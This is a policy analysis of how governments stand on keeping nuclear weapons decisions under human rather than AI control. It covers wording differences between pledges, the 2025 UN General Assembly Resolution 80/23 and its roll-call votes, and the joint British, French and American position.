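# Where states stand on keeping nuclear weapons under human control

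## What states are asked to accept, and in which forums

Human control of nuclear weapons is the principle that people, not artificial intelligence (AI), should decide whether to use a nuclear weapon and should govern the systems behind that decision. It mainly concerns nine states. The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), a 1968 agreement to limit their spread, recognises five of these as nuclear-weapon States: the United States, Russia, China, Britain and France. India, Pakistan and North Korea also have nuclear weapons, and Israel almost certainly does. Since 2022, governments have proposed, amended, voted on and deleted wording on human control at NPT conferences, in the UN General Assembly and in two less formal initiatives on military AI. The most recent appeal came on 4 December 2026 from the 75 parties to the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons (TPNW),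 which bans the weapons for its members. All nine nuclear-armed states boycotted their meeting, according to 95.5 WSB's *UN conference urges nuclear nations to ensure human control of all weapons* (2026), an Associated Press report.

Governments disagree about how much of the system behind a launch order people must control, and about which body can legitimately ask them for a commitment. They seldom disagree about whether a computer should be free to start a nuclear war.

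### From a warning to a launch order

That machinery is called nuclear command, control and communications (NC3). It comprises the people, procedures, sensors, computers and links that warn of attack, inform leaders, and carry and authenticate launch orders. States disclose little about it. The American version is the best known, but the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2025), a briefing for the US Congress, gives only an estimate of its size, about 250 separate systems on the ground, in the air and in space.

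If a missile leaves a silo in Russia, infrared satellites detect the launch and ground radars track the missile as it comes over the horizon. A warning centre combines these reports and judges whether an attack is under way. Under a rule known as dual phenomenology, it must base that judgement on two independent sources that rely on different physical principles, such as infrared and radar, so that a fault in one sensor is not mistaken for an attack.

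If the signs point to an attack, the President joins an emergency call with the defence secretary, the country's highest-ranking officer and other senior commanders. They give their assessment and explain the options, which come from a book of prepared war plans. If there is time, the President can ask Strategic Command, the headquarters responsible for US nuclear forces, to draw up another. The President alone decides, and the Congressional Research Service says in its account of launch authority that neither the military nor Congress can overrule the decision. The President then proves his identity with codes from a card he carries. The order goes to the Pentagon and Strategic Command, and then over hardened satellites and relay aircraft to the crews of bombers, submarines and missile silos.

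A missile from Russian territory needs about 30 minutes to reach the United States, and one from a submarine near the coast perhaps half that. Some analysts estimate that, after detection and transmission, the President would have less than ten minutes to listen, think and decide. The United States received several false warnings of attack during the Cold War, and critics of prompt launch argue that a President who had acted on one of them would have started a nuclear war by mistake. Defenders reply that a President can always wait, and would be unlikely to read ambiguous data as an all-out attack. The dispute is much older than AI, but an AI tool that makes a warning arrive sooner or look more certain changes what a leader does in that time.

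AI could be used at any point in this chain. General Anthony Cotton, as head of Strategic Command, said that the command would use AI "to enable and accelerate human decision-making" while keeping a human in the loop.

### Four wordings and what they cover

The narrowest wording in circulation covers only the decision to use nuclear weapons. In November 2024 China and the United States affirmed the need to "maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". On an ordinary reading, this does not cover the satellites, the merging of data or the relay of orders.

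Two years earlier, France, the United Kingdom and the United States had made a broader commitment. In *Principles and responsible practices for Nuclear Weapon States* (2022), a working paper for an NPT conference, they undertook to keep "human control and involvement for all actions critical to informing and executing sovereign decisions" on nuclear use. The words "informing and executing" mean that the commitment covers the warning before a decision as well as the launch after it. However, each government judges for itself which actions are "critical", which limits the commitment.

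The UN General Assembly's Resolution 80/23, *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025), demanded human control and oversight over nuclear command, control and communications systems, including those that contain AI. This wording covers the whole system, so a program that schedules repairs to a relay aircraft would fall under it if the aircraft counts as part of the system.

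A legal ban on AI in nuclear command would prohibit the technology even under close human supervision, whereas the other three formulas allow a state to use AI as long as people stay in charge. If the ban took the form of a treaty, it would legally bind its parties.

The table applies the first three formulas to the stages of the chain. A ban would exclude AI from every row.

| Stage | What AI could do there | Decision-only wording | Critical-actions wording | Whole-system wording |
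|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warning | Pick out a missile launch in satellite or radar data | Not covered | Covered | Covered |
| Data fusion | Merge sensor reports into one judgement | Not covered | Covered | Covered |
| Advice | Rank the leader's options, predict the enemy's reply | Doubtful | Covered | Covered |
| Planning | Match weapons to targets in advance | Not covered | Covered if critical | Covered |
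| Decision | Order a launch in the leader's place | Covered | Covered | Covered |
| Transmission | Route an order around damaged links | Not covered | Covered if critical | Covered |
| Launch | Carry out a valid order without a crew | Doubtful | Covered | Covered |

A broader commitment is not necessarily a stronger one. In the three-power pledge of 2022, states that own nuclear weapons made a promise about their own conduct, whereas General Assembly resolutions are in general only recommendations, even when they use the word "demands". The wider formula also does not always set the higher standard at a given stage. "Oversight" could mean that a supervisor reviews a system's performance once a year, whereas "involvement" in each critical action seems to require someone at the console. Small additions to the wording matter too. *One Day To Go*, by Elbahtimy, compares a draft of the 2026 NPT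 outcome document with its successor. The earlier draft called for "full and effective maintenance at all times of human control", and the words "at all times" would have removed any excuse for relaxing control in a crisis, when the temptation to do so would be greatest.

### An AI warning tool under each wording

Suppose a state trains a model to read its satellite and radar data. One night the model gives a false warning, with high confidence, that missiles are on their way. Officers pass the warning up to the leader, who has eight minutes to decide, believes it and orders a launch.

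The case is invented, but the weaknesses behind it are familiar. In *Global Governance of the AI–Nuclear Nexus* (2026), Maÿlis Mennesson and Manoj Harjani of RSIS, a school of international studies in Singapore, write that data for training such a model are scarce, so a model that does well in simulation may perform poorly in real operation. They add that a model's advice can look more objective than a person's, and that operators under pressure may rely on it too heavily. Using a single model to interpret both the infrared and the radar data also weakens dual phenomenology, because one error in the model can appear in both, and the two sources are no longer really independent. However, a tool that merged the data faster and correctly would leave the leader more of the few minutes available to decide.

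A human made the decision, so the state complied with the decision-only wording. That wording does not require the leader to understand the situation well enough to question the alarm, though one could object that a leader who cannot question it has no meaningful control over the decision.

Under the critical-actions wording, whether the state kept its pledge depends on what the officers did. The alarm was critical to informing the decision, so people had to control that step too. If an analyst checked the model's report against raw data from a separate sensor and could have withheld it, the state has a good case that it complied. It probably broke its pledge if the report went straight to the leader's screen. The most likely case falls between these two and is harder to judge. An officer looked at the report, had ninety seconds and no grounds to doubt it, and pressed "forward". He was involved,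 but it is unclear whether he was in control.

The whole-system wording certainly covers the tool, but its requirements for the state are less clear. Testing by engineers, a commander with authority to switch the model off and a log of its errors might together count as oversight, even though none of them would have stopped this launch. Resolution 80/23 also urges nuclear-weapon States to affirm that such systems "will not autonomously initiate decisions" on nuclear use. Because the model started the time limit for a decision but gave no orders, a lawyer could argue either that it "initiated" the decision or that it did not.

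Only a ban gives a quick answer, and it rules out the tool even where the analyst checks every report. But a ban must define what it covers, and UNODA's *Artificial intelligence in the military domain*, a briefing page from the UN disarmament office, notes that there is no universally agreed definition of AI. Mennesson and Harjani count only systems that learn from large datasets as AI. Under that definition, a ban would not cover conventional warning software that follows rules written by programmers, although such software can also raise false alarms. They also list the definition of human control and what qualifies as oversight among the questions states have yet to settle, so two governments can sign the same text and build quite different systems.

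### How each forum turns a position into a record

The states party to the NPT meet periodically in a review conference and try to agree on a final document by consensus. Consensus is weaker than unanimity because it requires only that no state formally object, so a government may dislike much of a text and still let it pass (Ebo and Prizeman, *Revisiting consensus in multilateral disarmament negotiations*, 2026). If a state does object, the rules allow the conference to vote after a 48-hour pause. A two-thirds majority of those voting then adopts the text, provided that majority includes more than half of the states taking part. Most states think a document without consensus would be politically weak, so no review conference has ever used this rule to adopt a decision, and in practice one state can block a text.

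A single state's objection can also get a passage removed long before the conference ends. Delegations comment on the draft paragraph by paragraph, as the United Nations transcripts of the 2026 conference show, and the conference president revises it in response. Sethi and Samudra (2026) report that proposals for human control of nuclear command had unusually broad support early on. But the next revision of the draft dropped the wording on human control and left a general reference to the risks and benefits of emerging technologies. According to InDepthNews, Russia was the only state that had opposed the AI wording in earlier drafts.

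Ebo and Prizeman observe that in another disarmament body that works by consensus, states can "hide behind" the one delegation willing to object, so a single voiced refusal does not prove that everyone else was content. The 2026 conference was the third in a row to end without an agreed document, but Arms Control Association's *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* traces the impasse largely to a sentence about Iran, which the US delegation insisted on keeping and Iran refused to accept. The lack of an agreed document therefore does not show where states stand on AI.

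Each state's position is much easier to see in the General Assembly. Resolutions on disarmament go first to the First Committee, where all members may vote, and then to the full Assembly. Votes are routine, and in the 2025 session the committee voted on 49 of the 63 proposals it adopted. It also took 160 votes on single paragraphs, which let states reject one paragraph and support the rest. A state may also give its reasons in a short statement called an explanation of vote. On Resolution 80/23 the Assembly recorded 118 votes in favour, 9 against and 44 abstentions, which leaves 22 of the 193 members with no recorded position. However, negotiators are less likely to treat language that passed by a vote as settled when they draft the next text.

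The other two initiatives keep a list of supporters but no record of states that object. REAIM, a series of summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain, produces outcome texts that governments can endorse. Governments can also endorse the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of AI and Autonomy, a non-binding text that the United States launched in 2023.

The meaning of a state's silence therefore depends on the forum. At an NPT conference, a state that says nothing when the president puts the text forward has consented to it. In the Assembly, a state that casts no vote has taken no position, and its delegate may simply have been absent. A government missing from a REAIM list may object to the text, distrust its sponsors, or not have got round to signing. Abstention is a deliberate, public act, possible only where there is a vote. It neither helps nor stops a resolution,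 and without an explanation it can reflect anything from mild sympathy to muted opposition. A vote against is the clearest refusal, but it rejects the text as a whole in that forum, not necessarily the principle of human control.

The rules of the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons (TPNW) allow decisions by a two-thirds vote, though its first three meetings took every decision by consensus. The December 2026 boycott is evidence of what the nuclear-armed states think of a treaty that would abolish their arsenals, but not of what they think about AI.

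### National policy and support for a text

A government can keep its own weapons under human control and still refuse to endorse that commitment in a document written by others. In the United States, for example, the 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, the executive's periodic statement of nuclear policy, promised a human in the loop for all actions critical to the President's decision. Congress then stated in a defence act for 2025 that AI should not compromise the principle of "positive human actions" in carrying out a presidential order. Later in 2025, the United States voted against Resolution 80/23. Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* reports the vote alongside the American objection to a companion resolution, which the delegation described as a step towards a "global governance regime" for AI.

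That objection is to international rule-making, and the vote should not be read as a plan to automate the launch order. A government might also refuse because it finds the wording too broad, because it would rather settle the matter privately with its rivals, or because the text calls for publishing doctrine it prefers to keep secret.

A yes vote is just as easy to over-interpret. A state without nuclear weapons has no launch procedure to change, so its yes vote shows what it wants from other states. A nuclear-armed state's endorsement of a text is evidence of what it will say in public, but only weak evidence of how its warning centre works, because no outsider can inspect the software.

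## The 2025 General Assembly vote and its follow-up

On 1 December 2025, 171 governments cast a recorded vote on Resolution 80/23, the General Assembly's text on AI in nuclear command. None of the nine nuclear-armed states voted for it, and nearly all the governments that rely on the United States for nuclear protection abstained. A government could object to much of the resolution without objecting to human control, so interpreting the vote requires knowing what the resolution contains.

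### Mexico's draft

Mexico wrote the resolution. Its delegation opened consultations in July 2025 and presented the draft to the First Committee on 30 October. In UN Transcripts' *First Committee, 21st plenary meeting* (2025), the Mexican delegate said the draft ("This is your text") grew out of proposals from other delegations. He added that the consultations had shown a willingness to talk that the committee generally lacks. In a statement after the vote, which the UN also transcribed, Egypt thanked Mexico for its leadership.

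Mexico probably submitted the draft, numbered L.56, around 16 October, the date the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies (2026) gives for the next-numbered draft. The UN adds "Rev." to a draft's number when sponsors reissue it, as it did that year with a text on the Disarmament Commission, but L.56 never received the suffix. Its last two paragraphs, as the center reproduces them, match the adopted resolution word for word. Mexico and its partners seem to have negotiated the text before submitting it.

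The Mexican delegate did not list what he had conceded. Several phrases in the text read like concessions, though some may have been in Mexico's first version. Nuclear-weapon States are to inform relevant forums about their policies on AI in nuclear command only "voluntarily" and "without prejudice to national security". One paragraph also praises what AI might do for disarmament, which would be unnecessary if the text were purely a warning.

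Mexico itself pointed out another limit of the draft, which was that it created no new process or mechanism and cost nothing. Money was a concern that autumn. When Brazil and Norway proposed a group of experts on verifying disarmament, they put off its first meeting until 2027 to avoid adding to the 2026 budget. By asking for no money, Mexico removed an easy objection, but it also left nobody responsible for following up on the resolution.

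Fifteen other states sponsored the text. Austria, El Salvador, Kazakhstan, Kiribati and Malta joined at the start, and ten more joined later, including Brazil, Chile, Indonesia and Ireland. More than half of the sixteen sponsors are Latin American, and none belongs to NATO. Language in the wider debate that October was more heated than in the draft. *First Committee Monitor, Vol. 23, No. 4*, the bulletin of the disarmament campaign group Reaching Critical Will, quotes Cameroon as saying, "No algorithm should ever decide the fate of humanity."

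### The preamble

In the opening paragraphs, the UN General Assembly reaffirms that the total elimination of nuclear weapons is "the only absolute guarantee" against their use. It recalls its 1978 special session, at which it asked all states to consider proposals for preventing nuclear war, where possible through international agreement. It also acknowledges an urgent need for risk reduction, meaning measures that make nuclear use less likely without reducing or abolishing arsenals, but adds that such measures are no substitute for disarmament.

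The phrase "pending the total elimination of nuclear weapons" appears once in the preamble and in three of the four operative paragraphs, which state what the Assembly wants. It is repeated because a resolution that asked only for human control might seem to accept nuclear weapons as long as people run them. Mexico told the committee to read every measure in the expectation of complete disarmament. The phrase also makes the text harder to support for governments whose defence depends on keeping nuclear weapons, or on an ally keeping them, whatever they think about AI.

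Two paragraphs of the resolution set out the dangers of AI. In the first, which deals with human decision-making, the Assembly warns that if AI drives decisions connected with nuclear command, human control could weaken, and leaders could have a distorted view of events and less time to act. Any of these could raise the risk of an accidental, unintended or unauthorised launch. The Assembly is most worried about "the most sensitive and critical stages such as decision to launch". Its level of concern therefore depends on the stage of the command chain, much as in the French and British pledge, but the demand later in the resolution applies equally to the whole system.

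The sixth paragraph of the preamble, the second on danger, attributes "inherent technical limitations" to AI systems, including malfunction, intrusion by outsiders and biases that affect training data and design. It warns that these could produce "hallucinations" and other misleading outputs with catastrophic results. The drafting is loose. It lists automation bias among the defects of data or algorithms, though the term usually means a person's habit of trusting a machine too much. "Hallucination" is a term for what language models make up, and it fits awkwardly on a radar classifier that reports a missile where there is none. The word most likely to trouble a defence ministry is "inherent", because it implies that better engineering will not cure the faults. Delegations voted on this paragraph separately.

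The Assembly next takes note of the November 2024 statement by China and the United States on human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons, and urges "other similar explicit declarations". It then quotes the broader formula, which covers actions critical to informing and executing a decision, and describes it as the long-standing policy of France and Britain. The United States also endorsed that formula in 2022, but the resolution associates it only with the narrower one. Russia is the only nuclear-weapon State that neither paragraph mentions, so the request for further declarations applies mainly to Russia and to the four nuclear-armed states outside the NPT's recognised five.

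The Assembly only "takes note" of the two statements, which is the most neutral wording available. It does not welcome either statement or choose between the two formulas.

The preamble ends by noting that AI might help states verify that others are dismantling weapons, and the Assembly wants research on this promoted. It also asks that AI applications related to nuclear weapons contribute to risk reduction "in support of nuclear disarmament". That request makes sense only if such applications will exist, and the resolution would not prohibit them.

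### The demand and the requests

In the first operative paragraph, the Assembly demands that human control and oversight "is maintained" over nuclear command, control and communications systems, whether or not they use AI. The demand is not addressed to particular states, so it applies to all nine that have nuclear weapons. It is milder than it sounds, because "maintained" implies that people are in control now. A government could therefore accept it without admitting any fault or changing any procedure.

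The second paragraph would change more. It urges nuclear-weapon States that have not yet done so to adopt and publish policies stating that command systems containing AI will stay under human control and oversight and will not start a decision on nuclear use by themselves. States should be "affirming and operationalizing" this, so officials would have to turn the principle into procedures as well as declare it. They should also tell relevant forums what they have done.

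If "nuclear-weapon States" has its NPT meaning here, the first paragraph's requirement to keep human control applies to India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea, but the second paragraph's request to publish does not. The words "that have not yet done so" could also let France and Britain argue that they published their policy years ago. But their pledge covers critical actions, and the Assembly asks for control over every command system that contains AI, so on a strict reading they would still have more to do. The second paragraph sets no deadline and names nobody to judge whether a published doctrine is good enough.

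The third paragraph stresses an urgent need to develop common understandings and confidence-building measures. Such measures are practical steps, such as notifications, that reassure rivals about each other's intentions. The paragraph directs this work to existing bodies, "within the respective mandates of the disarmament machinery", and to meetings of treaty parties and regional forums. The fourth puts the subject on the provisional agenda of the Assembly's next session, the eighty-first, which began in September 2026.

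### The counts

The First Committee approved the draft by 115 votes to 8, with 44 abstentions, and the General Assembly adopted it by 118 to 9, again with 44 abstentions. Attendance may explain much of the change, since 167 states voted in the committee and 171 in the Assembly. The United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee* (2025) lists the nine opponents as Argentina, Burundi, the Central African Republic, North Korea, France, Israel, Russia, Britain and the United States. The official committee roll call, in the UN General Assembly's *List of proposals contained in the report of the First Committee* (2025), lists the same opponents except the Central African Republic, which did not vote on the draft in committee although it voted on other nuclear texts at that meeting.

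Sources give different dates for the committee vote. The Arms Control Association dates it to 6 November 2025, but the official list places it on 31 October, at the committee's 22nd meeting. The transcript from 30 October supports the earlier date, because both the chair and the Mexican delegate announced the vote for the next morning. The later date may have arisen because the committee voted on other drafts on 6 November, at its 26th meeting.

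The committee could have adopted the text without a vote, as it did with some others that year. According to Reaching Critical Will's *Draft Resolutions, Voting Results, and Explanations of Vote from First Committee 2025* (2025), the United States, Britain, France and Russia asked for votes on the text or on parts of it. China was the only nuclear-weapon State that did not. Delegations voted on two paragraphs separately and then on the whole text. The figures in the table are votes for, votes against and abstentions.

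| Vote | First Committee, 31 October | General Assembly, 1 December |
|---|---|---|
| AI's technical limitations (sixth preamble paragraph) | 94–8–47 | 104–7–47 |
| Place on the 2026 agenda (operative paragraph 4) | 101–7–43 | 104–8–44 |
| Whole text | 115–8–44 | 118–9–44 |

The paragraphs received less support than the whole text mostly because some states did not vote on them. In committee, 23 states voted for the whole text but not for the paragraph on technical limitations. Of these, 17 cast no vote on the paragraph and the other six (Cyprus, Laos, Liberia, Namibia, Switzerland and Timor-Leste) abstained.

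States did not vote separately on the first operative paragraph, so no count shows support for the principle of human control apart from the disarmament language, the description of AI's faults and the request to publish doctrine. A government that agreed with the demand for human control but disliked the rest of the resolution could say so only in a speech.

### The roll call

The nuclear-armed states did not all vote the same way. The next table gives their votes in committee, where the official list records how each state voted on each question.

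| States | AI's technical limitations | Place on the 2026 agenda | Whole text |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States, Russia, Britain, France, Israel | No | No | No |
| North Korea | Abstained | Abstained | No |
| China, India | Abstained | Abstained | Abstained |
| Pakistan | Yes | Abstained | Abstained |

RSIS observes that every nuclear weapons state either abstained on or opposed the resolution, and calls this unsurprising. Pakistan did not support the resolution as a whole, but it voted for the sixth preamble paragraph, the most pessimistic technical passage in the text, which mentions hallucinations and inherent limitations. North Korea abstained on both paragraphs that were put to separate votes, then voted against the full resolution.

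Of NATO's 32 members, France, Britain and the United States voted no and the other 29 abstained, including Hungary and Türkiye, which often break with their allies. The European Union split three ways. France voted no, 22 members abstained, and the four members outside NATO (Austria, Cyprus, Ireland and Malta) voted yes. The only other European states to vote yes were Andorra, Liechtenstein, Moldova, San Marino and Switzerland, which are also outside NATO.

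The United States also offers extended deterrence, a promise to defend allies with nuclear weapons, to Japan, South Korea and Australia. Japan and South Korea abstained. Australia voted yes on both paragraphs and on the whole text, the one clear exception among states under American nuclear protection. Russia's allies were more divided than America's. Belarus abstained, but Kyrgyzstan and Tajikistan voted yes, and Kazakhstan was one of the original sponsors.

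The paragraph on the 2026 agenda divided the abstainers. Belgium, Canada and Japan voted to keep the subject before the Assembly but abstained on the resolution as a whole, so their reservations were about its wording or framing rather than about discussing the matter at the UN. The other 27 NATO abstainers did not vote for the agenda paragraph. South Korea was the most unusual case among the allies, since it abstained on the agenda paragraph and the whole resolution but voted against the paragraph on technical limitations. Argentina, Burundi and South Korea were the only states without nuclear weapons to oppose any part of the resolution in committee.

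Other votes suggest that these abstentions express limited hostility. At the same meeting on 31 October, all 32 NATO members voted against a broad disarmament resolution, "Towards a nuclear-weapon-free world". Twenty-nine of them abstained on Mexico's text, a softer position than their usual no. The Assembly's annual resolution supporting the TPNW received 119 votes in December, one more than Mexico's AI text, but 45 states opposed it, five times as many as opposed Mexico's, and only 12 abstained.

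Two parties to the TPNW, Fiji and Mongolia, were among the abstainers, which is surprising because both have given up nuclear weapons by treaty. Neither abstention appears to have been a mistake, since each delegation also abstained on both paragraphs put to separate votes. Earlier that day, Fiji had also abstained on the broad disarmament resolution, unlike most of the treaty's members, so its caution went beyond AI. Mongolia had voted for that resolution, which makes its abstention on Mexico's harder to understand. It may have abstained out of caution towards its only neighbours, Russia, which voted no, and China, which abstained, but it did not take the floor to explain its vote.

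Reaching Critical Will lists fourteen governments that explained their votes on the draft, but only four of them (China, India, Japan and Pakistan) had abstained. Some of the others explained why they had supported it. The committee's record contains no explanation from the 29 NATO members that abstained.

### Three noes without a stated reason

Argentina, Burundi and the Central African Republic have no nuclear weapons, and none of them is on Reaching Critical Will's list of governments that explained their votes. Their motives can only be inferred from their other votes.

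Argentina voted against the whole text and both paragraphs put to separate votes. At the same meeting, only Argentina, Israel and the United States opposed a resolution on a nuclear-weapon-free zone in the Middle East, which suggests that Argentina's closeness to Washington played a part in its votes. But Argentina did not always vote with the United States. It voted for the expert group on disarmament verification, which only the United States and Russia opposed, and abstained on the Assembly's general resolution about military AI, which the United States voted against.

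Burundi, by contrast, voted for the broad disarmament resolution that all of NATO rejected, so hostility to disarmament cannot explain its position. In December it opposed all three texts on AI or autonomy in weapons: Mexico's on nuclear command, the general one on military AI, and one on lethal autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without further human action. It seems to object to UN resolutions on this technology, or to something they have in common, rather than to the nuclear command text in particular.

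The Central African Republic had also supported the broad disarmament resolution in committee. It voted no in December after casting no vote in October, and it neither opposed nor abstained on the general military-AI text. Its no vote is the hardest of the three to explain, and the evidence fits a last-minute instruction or a mistake at the voting panel as well as it fits a considered policy.

### The vote on military AI in general

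On the same day in December, the Assembly adopted Resolution 80/58, *Artificial intelligence in the military domain and its implications for international peace and security*, by 167 votes to 5, with 5 abstentions. It follows Resolution 79/239, adopted under the same title on 24 December 2024, which Mexico's text mentions in its preamble. For the committee vote on 80/58, Reaching Critical Will lists 163 yes votes and the Arms Control Association lists 166. Both list five noes and five abstentions.

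| Resolution | For | Against | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80/23, AI in nuclear command | 118 | 9 | 44 |
| 80/58, military AI in general | 167 | 5 | 5 |

Burundi, North Korea, Israel, Russia and the United States opposed both resolutions, so their objections were not limited to nuclear weapons. France, Britain and the Central African Republic opposed only the nuclear resolution and did not abstain on 80/58. Argentina went from voting no to abstaining.

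The abstentions changed far more. Argentina, Belarus, Iran, Nicaragua and Saudi Arabia abstained on resolution 80/58. Of these, only Belarus was among the 44 states that had abstained on Mexico's draft in committee. China, India, Pakistan, Japan, South Korea and all 29 of the NATO members that had abstained on Mexico's draft neither voted against 80/58 nor abstained on it, and with 167 votes in favour, nearly all of them must have voted yes. Iran and Saudi Arabia had backed Mexico's draft in committee but abstained on 80/58.

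The word "nuclear" may not explain the whole difference in votes between resolution 80/58 and Mexico's resolution. Under 80/58, the Assembly convenes informal exchanges in Geneva, where states can discuss a report by the Secretary-General on military AI. Mexico's resolution calls on governments to meet standards of conduct and publish their doctrines. States can support a meeting more easily than such demands, so a mild resolution on nuclear command might have drawn more votes than Mexico's did.

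Still, the paragraph votes suggest that the subject mattered a good deal. Opponents of 80/58 forced separate votes on 14 of its paragraphs, and none drew more than 12 abstentions in either the committee or the Assembly. The least demanding operative paragraph in Mexico's text, which only puts an item on an agenda, drew 43 abstentions in committee and 44 in the Assembly. Dozens of governments will discuss military AI at the UN and let others write resolutions about it, but become reluctant when the discussion turns to nuclear command.

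### After the vote

RSIS overstates the role of an agenda item when it describes the resolution as having established "a key platform" for further talks between states. Any delegation can table a new draft or make a speech under the item, but it has no staff, meeting dates or report of its own, and it lapses after one session unless the Assembly renews it. Resolution 80/58, by contrast, provides for meetings in Geneva. *The UNGA Blueprint on AI in NC3* (2026), from the Indian think tank Observer Research Foundation, more accurately calls the nuclear text a cautious move towards risk reduction, limited by rivalry between states and by the divide between those with nuclear weapons and those without.

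The Assembly had also asked meetings of treaty parties to take up the matter, and two did so in 2026. The NPT review conference dropped its wording on human control between drafts, while the TPNW parties issued their appeal in December. *Piden 75 países mantener bajo control humano las armas nucleares*, a report in the Mexican newspaper Periódico Zócalo, says the appeal closed their conference.

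## Britain, France and the United States: a joint pledge and a joint vote against

Mexico quoted a British and French promise in the preamble of Resolution 80/23, and both governments voted against the resolution. The United States, which had made the same promise with them in 2022, also voted against it. On the day of the committee vote, the three governments explained their votes in a joint statement that repeated the promise.

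### The 2022 working paper

The three-power pledge first appeared in a working paper dated 29 July 2022, three days before an NPT review conference opened in New York. The pledge is one sentence in a nine-item list on risk reduction. France, the United Kingdom and the United States introduced the list as elements "that the Review Conference could endorse", so they were offering the wording to other governments as well as describing their own conduct.

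Neither the sentence nor the rest of the paper mentions artificial intelligence, so the pledge applies to automation of any kind, including older rule-based warning software that some definitions of AI leave out.

The three states promised human control only over actions that inform or execute a decision on "nuclear weapons employment", meaning use. Raising the alert level or sending another submarine to sea is not use, although a rival could take either as preparation for an attack. On a plain reading, a government could let an AI system manage such moves and still keep the pledge. The pledge calls decisions on use "sovereign", which leaves them to each state's own leaders and gives allies and international bodies no part in them. The three wrote that they would "maintain" human control "consistent with long-standing policy", so by their own account they were already doing what they promised.

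Two other items in the list deal with the same danger. In one, the governments say they maintain procedures to give leaders enough time in a crisis to gather information and consider what to do. In the other, they say they keep their weapons under "persistent positive control" to prevent accidents and unauthorised detonations. If an AI alarm rushed a leader into a launch, the state would have trouble reconciling the launch with the item on time, even if an officer had checked the alarm. The paper therefore commits the three states to more than the one sentence that governments now quote.

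### Where the three have repeated it

The Arms Control Association's *"Human in the Loop" and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance*, a factsheet last reviewed in July 2026, traces the wording from one document to the next. The table combines the factsheet's entries with the joint explanation of vote.

| Date | Document | Commitment |
|---|---|---|
| June 2022 | British Defence AI Strategy | Human political control of British nuclear weapons "at all times" |
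| August 2022 | Joint working paper for the NPT conference | The three-power pledge |
| 2024 | REAIM "Blueprint for Action", which all three endorsed | The same formula, as a principle for every state |
| October 2025 | Joint explanation of vote on Mexico's draft | The pledge, as a "long-standing commitment" |
| 2026 | French national report to the NPT conference | A reference to the 2022 pledge |

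The most significant change is in the REAIM version. The three had written "we will maintain", while the states that endorsed the Blueprint called it "especially crucial to maintain" human control and involvement. The three were therefore willing to see their formula become a general standard, at least in a voluntary text they had helped to shape.

At the 2026 NPT conference, France cited the pledge in its national report, in a section on control over nuclear weapons and the decision to use them. French speakers did not mention AI, even when Lazar-Sury (2026), in *Statement by Ambassador Anne Lazar-Sury*, set out a five-point plan that began with reducing strategic risks. But she aligned France with the European Union, whose statement welcomed the three-power pledge and called on Russia and other states with nuclear weapons to follow suit. The United States restated its own version of the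 pledge in its national report. Britain noted the opportunities that AI offers, but in a statement on safeguards, the inspections meant to catch any diversion of civil nuclear material to weapons.

InDepthNews reported that only Russia opposed the human-control language in early drafts of the conference's final document. If that is correct, Britain, France and the United States were willing to allow such wording in May 2026, six months after they had voted against Mexico's text.

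### The explanation of 31 October 2025

France's delegate spoke for all three governments. France, the United Kingdom and the United States' *Explanation of vote* (2025) covers nine drafts, with only three sentences on Mexico's draft. The governments said they had been unable to support that draft because it "does not sufficiently reflect the potential benefits of the use of artificial intelligence applications", and then repeated the pledge. According to the transcript in United Nations' *First Committee, 23rd plenary meeting* (2025), the American delegate added nothing on AI in nuclear command when he explained other US votes on 3 November, and referred the committee to the French statement.

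The complaint describes the resolution accurately. The UN General Assembly mentions only benefits for disarmament, such as help with verification. It does not mention the kinds of benefits that a state intending to keep its weapons would look for, such as merging sensor data faster, spotting an intruder in a command network or giving a president more time to think.

The objection that the text left out benefits of AI is a weaker reason for voting no. Switzerland also thought the text could have shown better how AI might reduce the risk of nuclear war, but it voted yes. Japan wanted a better balance between risks and opportunities, and abstained. Britain, France and the United States also voted against the paragraph that put the subject on the Assembly's 2026 agenda. That paragraph does not describe AI, and another session would have given them a chance to add the benefits they found missing.

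Britain's vote is particularly hard to explain by the stated reason. In the views on military AI that it sent to the UN after resolution 79/239, Britain listed verifying arms control agreements among AI's benefits, and Mexico's text covers something similar. Britain also warned of malfunctions, poisoned data, shorter decision times and operators who trust an algorithm too much. It then voted against the preamble paragraph that lists many of the same faults. It may have disliked the word "inherent", since its own paper treats these faults as risks that safeguards and good practice can reduce.

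Some accounts make the joint statement sound more specific than it was. Mennesson and Harjani of RSIS write that the three states objected to a failure to reflect AI's potential benefits "for NC3 systems", but the quoted words are the researchers' own. The three states spoke of AI applications in general and did not say in this statement that they wanted AI in nuclear command.

### Reasons the three did not give

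Britain, France and the United States rely on nuclear deterrence, but they had already accepted disarmament language much like the Assembly's. In April 2025 they put their names to *Reducing the risk of nuclear conflict* (2025), a working paper for the NPT from Argentina and 16 other states. The paper calls the elimination of nuclear weapons "the only absolute guarantee against their use", which is almost exactly how the Assembly's text opens. It also uses the phrase "pending the total elimination of nuclear weapons" and says that risk reduction is no substitute for disarmament. The Assembly's opening line also covers the "threat of use", which is more awkward for states that rely on deterrence, but the difference is small.

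The joint explanation of vote also counts against this theory. On other drafts that day, the three states objected to disarmament language, rejecting references to the TPNW and disputing a line that described extended deterrence as "hastening nuclear decision-making". They could have made a similar complaint about Mexico's text but did not.

The verb "demands" is a more likely reason for the no votes. A government can interpret a voluntary promise as it chooses and may later revise it, but once the Assembly demands the same thing, other states have some standing to ask whether the government is complying. Mennesson and Harjani infer that the nuclear-weapon States that voted no wanted to guard against such expectations, which even a non-binding resolution can create. That would also explain the votes against the agenda paragraph, since recurring debate strengthens these expectations. However,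 none of the three states gave this as a reason.

The three may also have objected to the resolution's scope, which is wider than their pledge's. A defence ministry replacing old communications equipment could reasonably want to avoid arguing over whether every program in the new equipment is under adequate human control. There is no direct evidence that any of the three had this worry.

The Assembly's request that nuclear-weapon States publish their policies is easier for Britain, France and the United States to meet than the invitation to report on how they put human control into practice. In the 2022 working paper, the three had already committed themselves to "transparency of nuclear policy, doctrine, and budgeting". Britain and France are deliberately vague about when they would use nuclear weapons, but both say openly who would decide. Describing how officers check a warning algorithm,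 however, could show an adversary how to deceive it.

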